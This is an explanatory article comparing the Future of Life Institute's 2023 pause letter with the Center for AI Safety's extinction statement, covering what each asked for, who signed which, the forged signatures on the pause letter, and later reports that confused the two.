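# How the 2023 AI pause letter and the AI extinction statement get confused

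## What each text says and what it asks for

Two public texts about the dangers of artificial intelligence appeared about two months apart in the spring of 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (the pause letter), asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (the extinction statement) is a single sentence that ranks the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Some people signed both, and later accounts sometimes confuse the two by listing a signer of one as a signer of the other, or by describing the six-month pause as the point of the extinction statement.

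Both texts appeared after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model, on 14 March 2023, less than four months after its chatbot ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that has worked on extreme risks from technology since 2014, wrote and hosts the pause letter. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a newer organization, hosts the extinction statement. TIME describes CAIS as a San Francisco non-profit with more than a dozen employees, which Dan Hendrycks founded after finishing a doctorate in computer science at Berkeley.

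### The pause letter

FLI dated its letter 22 March 2023. An embargoed copy got onto social media early, and outlets including Fortune (2023) reported on it on 29 March, so either date can appear in later accounts.

The body of the FLI letter is about 590 words long. FLI begins by claiming that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose "profound risks to society and humanity", and describes labs racing to build digital minds that nobody, including their makers, can understand or reliably control. It then presents specific risks as four rhetorical questions: whether to let machines fill public discussion with propaganda and falsehood, whether to automate every job (including the satisfying ones), whether to build nonhuman minds that could come to outnumber and replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation.

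Propaganda and job losses are social harms that people would survive. Replacement and loss of control are closer to the subject of the extinction statement, and a reader who takes "replace us" literally can read it as extinction. But the letter never uses the word "extinction", and "existential" appears only in the titles of works in the footnotes and in some signers' affiliations. The computer scientist Nello Cristianini, in Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”*, examined the same four questions and found no specific pathway to extinction in any of them, which seems right.

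FLI argues that developers should build powerful AI systems only once there is good reason to think that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable, and that the reason must be stronger when the potential effects are bigger. It then cites OpenAI, which had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the leading developers to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. FLI responds, "That point is now."

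The pause letter's central request is that all AI labs immediately stop, for at least six months, training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", so a lab's private promise would not count, nor would a halt by some labs while a rival continued. If labs cannot arrange this quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium".

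FLI wanted labs and independent experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, with outside experts auditing them, so that any system that followed the protocols would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a very high bar. The precedent in FLI's footnote is a good deal laxer: the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, under which systems must not pose "unreasonable safety risk". FLI also asked for research to turn towards making existing systems more accurate, transparent and robust, and for developers to work with policymakers on governance. It listed seven measures as a minimum:

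1. regulators dedicated to AI;
2. oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power;
3. watermarking and similar tools, for telling real material from synthetic and for tracing leaked models;
4. auditing and certification;
5. liability for harm that AI causes;
6. public money for technical research on AI safety;
7. institutions that can cope with the economic and political disruption, above all to democracy.

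A government could adopt all seven measures while labs kept training, and a lab could stop training in a country that had adopted none of them. So supporting AI regulators or liability rules does not mean supporting the pause, even though the letter calls for both.

The proposed pause is narrower than the phrase "AI pause" suggests. In the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) calls for a step back from a race towards ever-larger, unpredictable models, not a pause on "AI development in general". FLI's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (first published 31 March 2023) adds that the pause would not cover all research and development, or any systems already on the market, so ChatGPT could have stayed online. FLI thought only "a very small pool of actors" could train anything the pause would cover.

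"More powerful than GPT-4" is harder to define. FLI wrote in its FAQ that most researchers regard a training run's total computation as a good proxy for the resulting system's power. A pause could therefore apply to training runs above some threshold. But FLI gave no number, and OpenAI had not published how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not look up the threshold. The wording is also inconsistent, since the letter says "more powerful" but elsewhere in the FAQ FLI writes of models "larger than GPT-4", and a larger model is not always more capable. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", as Meyer (2023) recalled two months later in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*.

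The pause is also open-ended, since six months is a minimum and FLI named no condition for ending it. In the FAQ, FLI conceded that the governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped that the pause would help gather the political will for them. It also said that every leading lab had to take part. It believed that the labs would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

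These explanations are FLI's own, and the FAQ opens with a disclaimer that its answers do not necessarily reflect the signers' views. FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several non-profits. Everyone else first learned of the letter when FLI asked them to sign it. A person who signed in March agreed to the words "more powerful than GPT-4" and may never have heard of a threshold for computation.

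### The extinction statement

The extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." It does not call for a pause or mention any lab, government, model or deadline.

CAIS published the sentence on 30 May 2023 under a preamble more than twice as long, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out. In the preamble, CAIS writes that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks of advanced AI, and that a succinct statement might overcome this and open up discussion. CAIS also wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts share the concern, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody else knows it, and so on. Without a public list of names, a few hundred researchers could each worry in private and think they were nearly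 alone.

The worry about speaking up seems to have been real. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he initiated the 2023 statement. He also said that the risk of human extinction had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Hendrycks gave a similar account to the New York Times. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quotes him calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

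Hendrycks told Roose that the one-sentence statement was meant to unite experts who might disagree about which risks were most serious or what to do about them, and that a menu of thirty possible interventions "dilutes the message". He told Fortune, where Meyer was comparing the two texts, that in a longer statement "people might object to small details". The statement proposes no policies, but he said he hoped it would inspire "additional thought" about which ones could reduce the risks. Meyer suspected that the vagueness also suited AI executives who did not want their options limited. In ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, Hendrycks described the audience as the public, which "deserves to know what the stakes are".

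The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) supported specific policies but left them out of the extinction statement. In its newsletter a week later, it said it supported several proposals from the AI ethics community, including legal liability for AI developers and a human power to override an AI system's decisions. Liability is also on FLI's list of seven, so both organisations wanted it, although the extinction statement doesn't mention it. People who signed the statement did not sign the newsletter, so their signatures don't show that they supported these proposals.

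### Demand, warning or ranking

Distinguishing three kinds of claim clears up much of the confusion. A demand is a call by a text's signers for named parties to take a specific action, and outsiders can later check whether those parties took it. A warning is a claim that some harm may happen, and it can be true even if no one can prevent the harm. A ranking of priorities is a claim about how much attention or effort one problem deserves compared with others.

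The pause letter warns of "profound risks" and calls on AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, with governments imposing a moratorium if the labs do not pause quickly. In late September 2023, an observer could have checked whether the leading labs had complied, though people might have disagreed about which systems were more powerful than GPT-4. The letter does little to rank AI as a priority, since FLI wants "commensurate care and resources" for advanced AI but does not compare it with other global problems.

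The extinction statement explicitly ranks priorities and implies a warning. Making it a priority to mitigate a risk only makes sense if you think the risk is above zero, so the signers appear to accept that the risk exists. They give no probability, date or mechanism. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) goes further than the statement, which only compares priorities, by claiming that the danger itself is "on Scale with Nuclear War".

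The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement because he accepted its ranking of AI risk, but he did not share its warning. Two days after it was published, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction at all. He had read the sentence as putting pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", and the headlines surprised him. He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction". His reading does not really fit the sentence, but it shows how heavily a careful reader could focus on the comparison.

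That leaves the phrase "should be a global priority". Is it a demand after all?

The extinction statement can be read as a request because it says what "should" be a global priority, which suggests that its signers wanted the priorities of May 2023 to change. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, took "global priorities" to mean the most important and urgent problems that humanity faces. If a new problem joins that list, money and attention have to be taken from other problems or uses. The statement's comparison with nuclear war and pandemics suggests how much, since governments already have treaties, agencies and budgets for nuclear weapons and pandemics. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks called for "global action" and "the same level of effort" as the world had put into nuclear risk. Many readers also took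 the statement as a call for action. The Decoder's *Existential risk* reported that AI's leading figures were calling for "global prioritization". In September 2023, according to ANSA (2023), the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, cited the warning while proposing a global panel on AI modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

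The extinction statement arguably asks for nothing, because it names no one to act and no definite action. DW observed on the day of its release that it leaves out how to mitigate the risk and who should be responsible for doing so. People with opposite policies can sign it. One signatory may want all frontier training to stop while another wants to keep building and spend more on safety research, and both can say they are treating extinction as a priority. The statement did not call for von der Leyen's panel, which was her own addition. The Center for AI Safety reported that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, replied to the statement by saying the government was "looking very carefully at this". That was an adequate reply to the statement, but it would have evaded the pause letter's request. Krueger, who initiated the statement, had to ask the Canadian committee separately for a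 slowdown or pause in AI development because the statement did not include one.

The extinction statement arguably makes no demand, if a demand means a specific action by a named party. Its phrase "should be a global priority" is normative and puts pressure on governments, but it doesn't specify what they should do. It is fair to report that the signers "called for" AI extinction risk to be a global priority, but not that the statement called for a pause, a regulator or a global panel.

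| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 22 March 2023 (in the news by 29 March) | 30 May 2023 |
| Publisher | FLI | CAIS |
| Length | About 590 words, plus footnotes | 22 words, plus a preamble |
| Risk named | Propaganda, loss of jobs, replacement by nonhuman minds, loss of control of civilisation | Human extinction |
| Action asked | Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months; write safety protocols; build up AI governance | No specific action; ranks the risk with pandemics and nuclear war |
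| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments if the labs do not act; policymakers and outside experts for the rest | Nobody named |

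## Who signed which, and which names were forged

Sam Altman and Bill Gates signed only the extinction statement, but their names have appeared on both lists of signers. Somebody else added their names to the pause letter in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) removed them. Altman signed the extinction statement that spring, so anyone who half remembers these events can easily confuse his real signature with the fake one.

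### The forged signatures

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) collected signatures through a form on the letter's web page, which anyone could fill in. At first it had no procedure for checking names before displaying them, so a false entry stayed up until someone noticed it and FLI deleted it. FLI had shared the letter under embargo, which let journalists read it early but not report on it until an agreed time. FLI explains in its FAQ that after that copy leaked, someone "maliciously added" people to the list before FLI was ready to publish widely.

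Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, an article for the news site Pirate Wires, that Altman and Gates were at the top of the pause letter's list of signatories before the embargo lifted. Altman's name was the bigger surprise, because he seemed to be asking his own company to stop training GPT-5, the rumoured successor to GPT-4. When Gorrell emailed FLI about it, Anthony Aguirre, then its vice-president and board secretary, replied that "the signatures of Sam Altman and Bill Gates were fake", and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting as soon as it found out.

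The tighter vetting did not work at first. Altman's name came back after the embargo lifted and the letter spread on Twitter, and the rapper Ja Rule then appeared at the top of the list. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* lists two more forged names: Xi Jinping, China's president, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist. The Xi entry should have been easy to catch, since whoever typed it misspelt "People's" in "People's Republic of China". LeCun was a much more plausible signer because he had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yoshua Bengio, who did sign. LeCun said on Twitter that he did not support the letter.

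FLI then stopped displaying new signatures but kept collecting them. In a notice that Gorrell reproduced, it blamed "high demand" and said that its vetting needed to catch up. It added that it had "independently and directly verified" the signatures near the top, and it repeats in the FAQ that those names are genuine. Neither assurance covers the other names, which made up most of the list. Vice reported that FLI had confirmed "all signatories" through direct communication, but that sentence comes straight after some famous names and probably refers only to them.

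The forgeries also made people doubt the genuine signatures. Several people who worked in AI told Gorrell that the list was "basically impossible to vet" and that they "didn't trust any of it". Krystal Hu, a Reuters reporter, confirmed that Elon Musk and Emad Mostaque, the chief executive of Stability AI, had signed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, vouched for Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. In *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, Perrigo (2023) noted that Altman's name had appeared and then disappeared, and warned that TIME could not verify every signature.

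Nobody seems to have published a total for the forgeries or identified who made them. The reported cases all involve famous people, which is to be expected however many forgeries there were, since a false entry for an obscure lecturer could stay on the list for years without anyone noticing. FLI's page now gives a contact address for people who think it has added their signature in error.

A name can also appear on the pause letter's page without a signature, in the footnotes. FLI cited a dozen works to support its claim about "profound risks", and Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* collected complaints from four of the experts behind them. One of them, Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut, objected that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make existing risks worse. Tegmark answered that citing people meant only that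 FLI took them to endorse the particular sentence, not the letter. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), who was also cited, told Reuters that he stood by the letter's contents. Dori-Hacohen and Hendrycks both signed the extinction statement two months later. A search for either name will therefore find it on both organisations' pages, though on FLI's it is a citation.

### How CAIS checked its names

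CAIS avoided most of this trouble by collecting its famous signatures before the page went public. Roose reported that CAIS first showed the sentence to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, and that from there it reached the major AI labs, where some employees signed. CAIS may have learned from FLI's embarrassment two months earlier, but that is a guess.

The Center for AI Safety said in its press release that it had verified signers "through email confirmation or personal contact". Its web page has a form for new signers, but anyone who entered a false name, such as "Xi Jinping", would have to answer a verification email. The center also warns of a small delay before it adds a signature.

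Email confirmation alone is fairly weak evidence that a signature is real, because anyone can open an email account in Bill Gates's name. Personal contact is much better, but CAIS has not said which signers got which check. The best-known signatures have some further support. CAIS named Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in a press release that news outlets around the world covered, and none of the three seems to have denied signing. No one seems to have found a forged signature on the extinction statement either.

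The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since moved to a similar system. According to a later open-letter page, every published signature goes through email verification, spam and duplicate filters, and review by a member of its vetting team. FLI labels people "verified" only if it has contacted them directly or they have publicly declared that they signed. It is unclear whether FLI later applied these checks to the names from March 2023.

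### How many people signed

The number of signatories reported for the pause letter depends a lot on the date. Perrigo reported more than 1,000 as the letter went public, and Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, gave a slightly higher figure on the morning of 29 March. By Friday 31 March, Reuters reported more than 1,800.

FLI's FAQ has the same date as the Reuters story but gives a much bigger count of "over 1800 CEOs and over 1500 professors", or about 3,300 people in those two groups alone. Both could be right. FLI was holding back signatures it had collected but not yet vetted, and it describes the FAQ as a live document, so the figure may be later than the date at the top. A Vice article about the letter's first week gives "more than 30,000". If the other figures are roughly correct, that can't be a first-week count, and it looks like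 a later total that someone edited in.

The letter eventually passed 30,000 signatures, but the total reported by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) has since fallen. A copy of FLI's page from 23 February 2026 shows 33,705 signatures. By May, the *FLI Open Letters* page showed 31,810, a drop of 1,895 in about three months, and the letter's own page showed the same number in August. Removing duplicates or false entries would explain the drop, but FLI does not appear to have given a reason. "More than 30,000" is safe for any recent date, but an exact total needs a date.

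The extinction statement had more than 350 signers on 30 May 2023. By October 2024, the Center for AI Safety listed well over 500 names.

FLI's total for the pause letter is about ninety times CAIS's total for the extinction statement, but that doesn't show that the pause was ninety times as popular. FLI's counter includes members of the public who filled in the form, while CAIS sorts the people it displays into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". A dentist, for example, could add one to FLI's count but would not obviously belong in either CAIS group.

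### Who is on which list

The table covers the people readers are most likely to look up. "Not listed" means that the name does not appear on the October 2024 copy of the Center for AI Safety page, which shows many more names than recent copies. The January 2026 copy showed only 50 names and omitted Tegmark, Aguirre and Bruce Schneier, who are all on the longer list, so a name's absence from the short list does not show that the person didn't sign.

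| Person | Known in spring 2023 as | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | AI researcher, University of Montreal | Signed | Signed |
| Stuart Russell | Computer scientist, UC Berkeley | Signed | Signed |
| Emad Mostaque | Chief executive, Stability AI | Signed, with reservations | Signed |
| Max Tegmark | President, FLI | Signed | Signed |
| Elon Musk | Chief executive, Tesla and SpaceX | Signed | Invited, not listed |
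| Steve Wozniak | Co-founder, Apple | Signed | Not listed |
| Yuval Noah Harari | Historian | Signed | Not listed |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist and author | Signed | Not listed |
| Sam Altman | Chief executive, OpenAI | Forged, then removed | Signed |
| Bill Gates | Co-founder, Microsoft | Forged, then removed | Signed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI researcher, formerly at Google | Did not sign | Signed |
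| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive, Google DeepMind | Did not sign | Signed |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | Did not sign | Signed |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist, Meta | Forged, then removed | Not listed |
| Xi Jinping | President of China | Forged, then removed | Not listed |

The people who signed both texts are well documented. Bengio defended the pause at a press conference in the letter's first week, and Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* named Russell among the signers alongside Musk and Wozniak. Mostaque's signature was genuine, although he tweeted that he did not think a six-month pause was "the best idea" or agree with everything in the letter. Tegmark saw the two texts as complementary, saying in a Reuters story carried by the radio station Hit 96.7, "Our letter mainstreamed pausing, this mainstreams extinction".

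Musk is the signer readers are most likely to put on the wrong list, because he was the public face of the pause letter and had warned about AI for years. On the day the extinction statement launched, Hendrycks told Reuters that CAIS had invited Musk to sign and "hopefully he'll sign it this week". Whether or not Musk ever signed, his name was not on the displayed list in October 2024. Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu, two co-founders of Musk's AI company xAI, were on it.

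Unlike Musk, LeCun signed neither document, though a fake signature in his name appeared on the pause letter. CAIS noted in its press release that Meta's leaders had not signed the extinction statement, and Hendrycks said CAIS had asked "many Meta employees" to sign. Meyer turned this into "no one from Meta", which may have been true at the time. The October 2024 list includes at least two Meta employees, a research scientist and a director of marketing science.

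A person's employer is generally a poor guide to which document they signed, because staff and leaders behaved differently. Perrigo found at least four Google employees on the pause letter, three of them from DeepMind, and Vice reported signers from Microsoft but none from OpenAI. The leaders of OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected a voluntary pause, according to PBS. The leaders who signed the extinction statement in May included Altman; Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer.

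Altman's and Gates's names were forged on the pause letter, but both men later signed the extinction statement. A reader could mistake a late-March screenshot of the pause letter for proof that Altman called for a halt to his own company's work, while another who remembers that the signature was debunked could wrongly dismiss his real one on the extinction statement. Aguirre, who told Gorrell that the two signatures on the pause letter were forgeries, is on the CAIS list with both men. The date of Gates's signature is less certain than Altman's, because CAIS named Altman in its launch press release but not Gates, whom it probably would have mentioned if he had already signed.

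### Why Altman, Gates and Hinton did not sign the pause letter

At an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April 2023, two weeks after the forgeries, Altman complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. He also said that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 at the time (SiliconANGLE, 2023). But he agreed with "parts of the thrust", according to Business Insider, and pointed out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between finishing its training and releasing it.

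A lack of nuance can't fully explain why Altman didn't sign the pause letter, since he then signed the extinction statement. Meyer remarked that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance than the letter, but that it drops the pause. That difference seems more important for the head of the company that had just released GPT-4. Altman was willing to accept some limits on his industry, and by the end of May he had expressed support for government licences for the makers of the most advanced models, but he had not agreed to stop training them.

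Gates objected to the pause itself. He told Reuters on 3 April that he didn't think "asking one particular group to pause solves the challenges", that AI had "huge benefits", and that people should "identify the tricky areas". In ThePrint's version of the interview, he also said he found it hard to see how a pause could work globally. Fortune (2023) raised the problem of enforcement, since companies all over the world would have to agree and a ban would have large holes.

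A month later, Gates gave a more alarming reason. Bove (2023), in *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*, reported that he was "scared" of AI falling into the wrong hands and opposed a pause because of what "bad guys" could do with the technology. The worry is that the people who obey a pause are the ones least likely to misuse AI. Someone who thinks this can consistently rank AI with pandemics and nuclear war and still oppose the pause, so Gates did not need to change his mind before signing the extinction statement.

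Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. He told The New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had left his job at Google, which he did that spring. He told CNN that he hadn't signed because people in China would not stop working on AI if people in America did. The first reason no longer applied once he resigned. The second, an objection to the pause close to Gates's, would have kept him from signing even if he had never worked for Google. Neither reason applied to the extinction statement, which contains no criticism of any company and no call for any country to stop.

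Hassabis's and Amodei's choices are harder to explain. Hassabis ran Google's main AI lab, so he presumably shared the company's rejection of a voluntary pause. There is even less evidence of Amodei's reasons.

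## What reports have got wrong

At least three published accounts get the two texts or their signers wrong, and a fourth probably does. Only two of the four swap one text for the other. The other two misplace a name or a phrase, which is a smaller mistake but can give readers the same false idea of who supported what.

### Wrong names

Longterm Wiki, an online reference site about AI risk, lists Geoffrey Hinton among the signers of the pause letter, but he signed only the extinction statement. The Future of Life Institute's own sample of the letter's prominent signers begins with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, followed by Stuart Russell. The institute would very likely have listed Hinton alongside them if he had signed.

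Longterm Wiki's automated check marked this record "confirmed", with a note that doesn't address the names. The check may have confirmed only that the letter exists, or that it asked for a pause, but readers will naturally apply the label to the list of signers too. The site's page on the extinction statement needs similar care. It shows a credibility rating of four out of five, which the site copied from its rating of the publisher, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), so the rating is not evidence that the site's own summary is right.

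Quartz wrongly named Yann LeCun, along with Hinton and Bengio, as a signer of the extinction statement. Roose also mentioned all three Turing Award winners that day, but noted that LeCun "had not signed as of Tuesday". LeCun was still not on CAIS's list in October 2024, when it was much longer.

Quartz may have listed LeCun as a signatory of the extinction statement out of habit. It introduces the three men as the "godfathers of AI", and journalists name them together so often that a reporter could easily add the third when only two had signed. The forged LeCun signature on the pause letter is another possible source, but Quartz doesn't mention that letter, so habit seems the better explanation. LeCun signed neither text, so Quartz did not move a real signature from one to the other.

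### A borrowed phrase and a borrowed demand

When Hinton left Google, DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported that he had told The New York Times that advances in AI posed "profound risks to society and humanity". That phrase comes from the opening of the pause letter. Goudarzi (2023), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* both attribute it to the letter.

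DW probably attributed the letter's words to Hinton by mistake. The quotation matches the letter exactly, Hinton had not signed the letter, and the writer clearly had it in mind, since a few paragraphs earlier DW describes its signers as warning of "potential risks to society and humanity". Without the interview itself, it remains possible that Hinton repeated the letter's words to the Times and DW quoted him correctly.

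DW published the story on 2 May, four weeks before the extinction statement existed, so it can't have confused the two texts. But anyone who finds the quotation now will see a famous signer of the extinction statement apparently using the pause letter's words.

The clearest mix-up is in *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Sydney. It describes "public letters calling for a 'pause' in AI research" that thousands of researchers signed and that sometimes put AI on a par with pandemics and nuclear war. Johnson cites both texts and says people call them "The Pause letters". But FLI's letter called for the pause and had the thousands of signatures, and the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes from CAIS's one-sentence statement.

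When reports use one name for both texts, they start to attribute facts about one to the other. Johnson, citing Whittaker, reports the objection that some of the main signatories of the Pause letters were chief executives with the power to enact a pause themselves. That describes Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who signed only the extinction statement. Among those who signed FLI's pause letter, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI comes closest to that description.

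Johnson also reports that 59% of 2,407 American respondents supported "the Pause letters". The figure comes from a June 2023 report by Jamie Elsey and David Moss, *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, whose title shows that they were asking about the extinction statement. The error is unusually hard to spot because polls on the pause gave nearly the same number. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might agree to a moratorium, puts support for FLI's six-month pause at about 60%.

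Johnson's thesis does list the two texts separately in its bibliography, with the right titles and publishers, so anyone who follows the citations can correct the mix-up. It also names only CAIS when it reports Bryson's complaint of "openly regulatory interference".

### Errors that have not turned up

Three other mistakes seem just as easy to make: saying that Altman signed the pause letter, that Elon Musk signed the extinction statement, or that FLI wrote the extinction statement. None of these appears in an ordinary search of the web, news and research papers, apart from the forged entry that briefly put Altman's name on FLI's page. Books, parliamentary hearings and newspaper corrections are harder to search and could well contain an example.

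Some reports nearly confuse the two texts. Engadget's *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war* opens by recalling warnings from "people involved like Elon Musk", then presents the extinction statement as "effectively confirming those fears". It doesn't list Musk as a signer of the statement, but he is the first person it names. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* keeps the two texts apart but calls the pause letter "similar" and "slightly lengthier", though the letter is about 27 times as long as the statement.

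### Reports that kept the texts apart

Much of the coverage on 30 May 2023 got the distinction right. Roose wrote in the New York Times that "another open letter" in March had called for a six-month pause, that a different non-profit had organised it, and that few people from the leading labs had signed it. Meyer wrote a whole article about the differences in Fortune. A separate Fortune (2023) report noted that the extinction statement, unlike the pause letter, set no specific goals beyond encouraging discussion.

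The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) called the signers of the extinction statement "another group". It added that the March letter lacked signatures from executives at the major AI companies and "went significantly further" by asking for a pause. Goudarzi also gave each text its own date and demand, although she wrote "ChatGPT-4" for GPT-4. Even DW told the two texts apart in its report on the extinction statement, four weeks after its story about Hinton.

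*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published three years later, describes the letter and the extinction statement separately, each with its own publisher and content. It slightly overstates the letter, though, by saying it explicitly warned that labs have an incentive to cut corners on safety. The letter describes an "out-of-control race", but the explanation that competitive pressure is the cause comes from FLI's FAQ.

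Nobody seems to have measured how often people confuse the two texts. A few errors and a few accurate reports aren't enough to estimate the rate, particularly when the accurate ones come from large newsrooms on launch day and the thesis appeared years later. The accurate reports do show that a journalist working from the two documents could easily tell them apart.

### Why the two texts are easy to confuse

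The most obvious cause of the confusion is timing. The two texts are dated just under ten weeks apart, and Hinton left Google between those dates. Someone looking back from 2026 may remember a single period of alarm when famous people signed something about AI.

The phrase "open letter" doesn't distinguish the two texts either. Roose used it for both. Quartz used it for the extinction statement, as did Longterm Wiki, which calls the statement a "landmark 2023 open letter". All three used the term correctly, since the Center for AI Safety's own page has the words "Open Letter" above the title, *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. "The 2023 open letter on AI" could therefore mean either text, and a writer who searches for that phrase to check a fact may land on the wrong one.

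Some people signed both, including Bengio, Russell and Max Tegmark. Hinton had his own reasons for not signing the pause letter in March, but someone who knows that Bengio signed both and that Hinton shares his worries could easily assume Hinton did too. Longterm Wiki may have made its mistake this way, though we can't tell from the site.

The two texts also share opponents. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote a reply to the pause letter in March with Timnit Gebru and two other researchers. In May, in a tweet that Goudarzi quotes, she compared the people behind the extinction statement to villains shouting "Look a monster!" Critics like Bender had much the same complaint about both texts, that they drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. Johnson was writing about that complaint, so it was convenient to treat the two texts as one target. This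 seems a likelier cause of Johnson's error than poor memory.

The pause letter also quotes OpenAI as saying that independent review and limits on growth may be needed. A careless reader could think this meant OpenAI endorsed the pause and assume that Altman had signed, especially after seeing the forged signature.

Accurate reporting may also add to the confusion. A good article about the extinction statement has to explain how it differs from the pause letter, so it mentions Musk. The Los Angeles Times mentions him in its second paragraph, and Roose, Meyer, Fortune and Cheddar do too. Anyone who skims such an article, or searches for "Musk" and "extinction", will find the two together, even though the article never reports that he signed the statement.

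These causes are all plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. As far as the published record shows, no one has asked the writers at Longterm Wiki or Quartz what happened.

### Later texts that blur 2023 further

In March 2024, days after Musk sued OpenAI, the company signed an open letter promising to build AI responsibly, along with Salesforce and other technology companies (Davalos, 2024). The headline, *OpenAI signs open letter to build AI responsibly*, could on its own lead someone to think that OpenAI had signed the pause letter.

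FLI's 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* is more confusing because it combines features of both 2023 texts. It is very short and has "Statement on" in its title, like the extinction statement, but it comes from FLI and makes a demand, like the pause letter. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses human intelligence) until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and controllably. Unlike the 2023 pause, the prohibition has conditions for ending it.

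The signatories changed as well. Dupré reports in *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon* that Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed FLI's 2025 statement. Altman, Amodei and Musk had not signed it at launch, though Musk had signed FLI's 2023 letter. Hinton has therefore now signed an FLI text asking for a halt to some AI development, but he did not sign the 2023 letter.

Dupré's account of 2023 is only just correct. She writes that Musk signed FLI's earlier letter calling for a pause on models more advanced than GPT-4, then adds that "Altman, too, has signed similar letters" asking for awareness of large-scale risks. "Awareness" fits the extinction statement, but "too" and "similar", so soon after the mention of a pause, suggest that Altman had also called for one. Naming the extinction statement would have prevented this.

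In 2026, the heads of the AI companies began asking for something closer to what FLI had wanted. On 28 July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies published a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The petition does not itself commit anyone to slowing down. The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* reports that Amodei signed and Altman did not, although Altman said in an interview that developers might need to slow down voluntarily.

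The petition has "more than 1,000" signers, which happens to be the figure many outlets gave for the pause letter when it came out. A hurried reader could also mistake Altman for a signer, because CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* opens with his meetings in Washington before introducing the petition.

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay with almost the same title as the petition, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, explains that Amodei feared "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps to build better AI, could outrun the companies' ability to control their models. Altman and Musk both backed his call to slow AI development, but Altman says in ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) that pacing doesn't mean stopping, only that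 development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". That position is much weaker than FLI's 2023 request.

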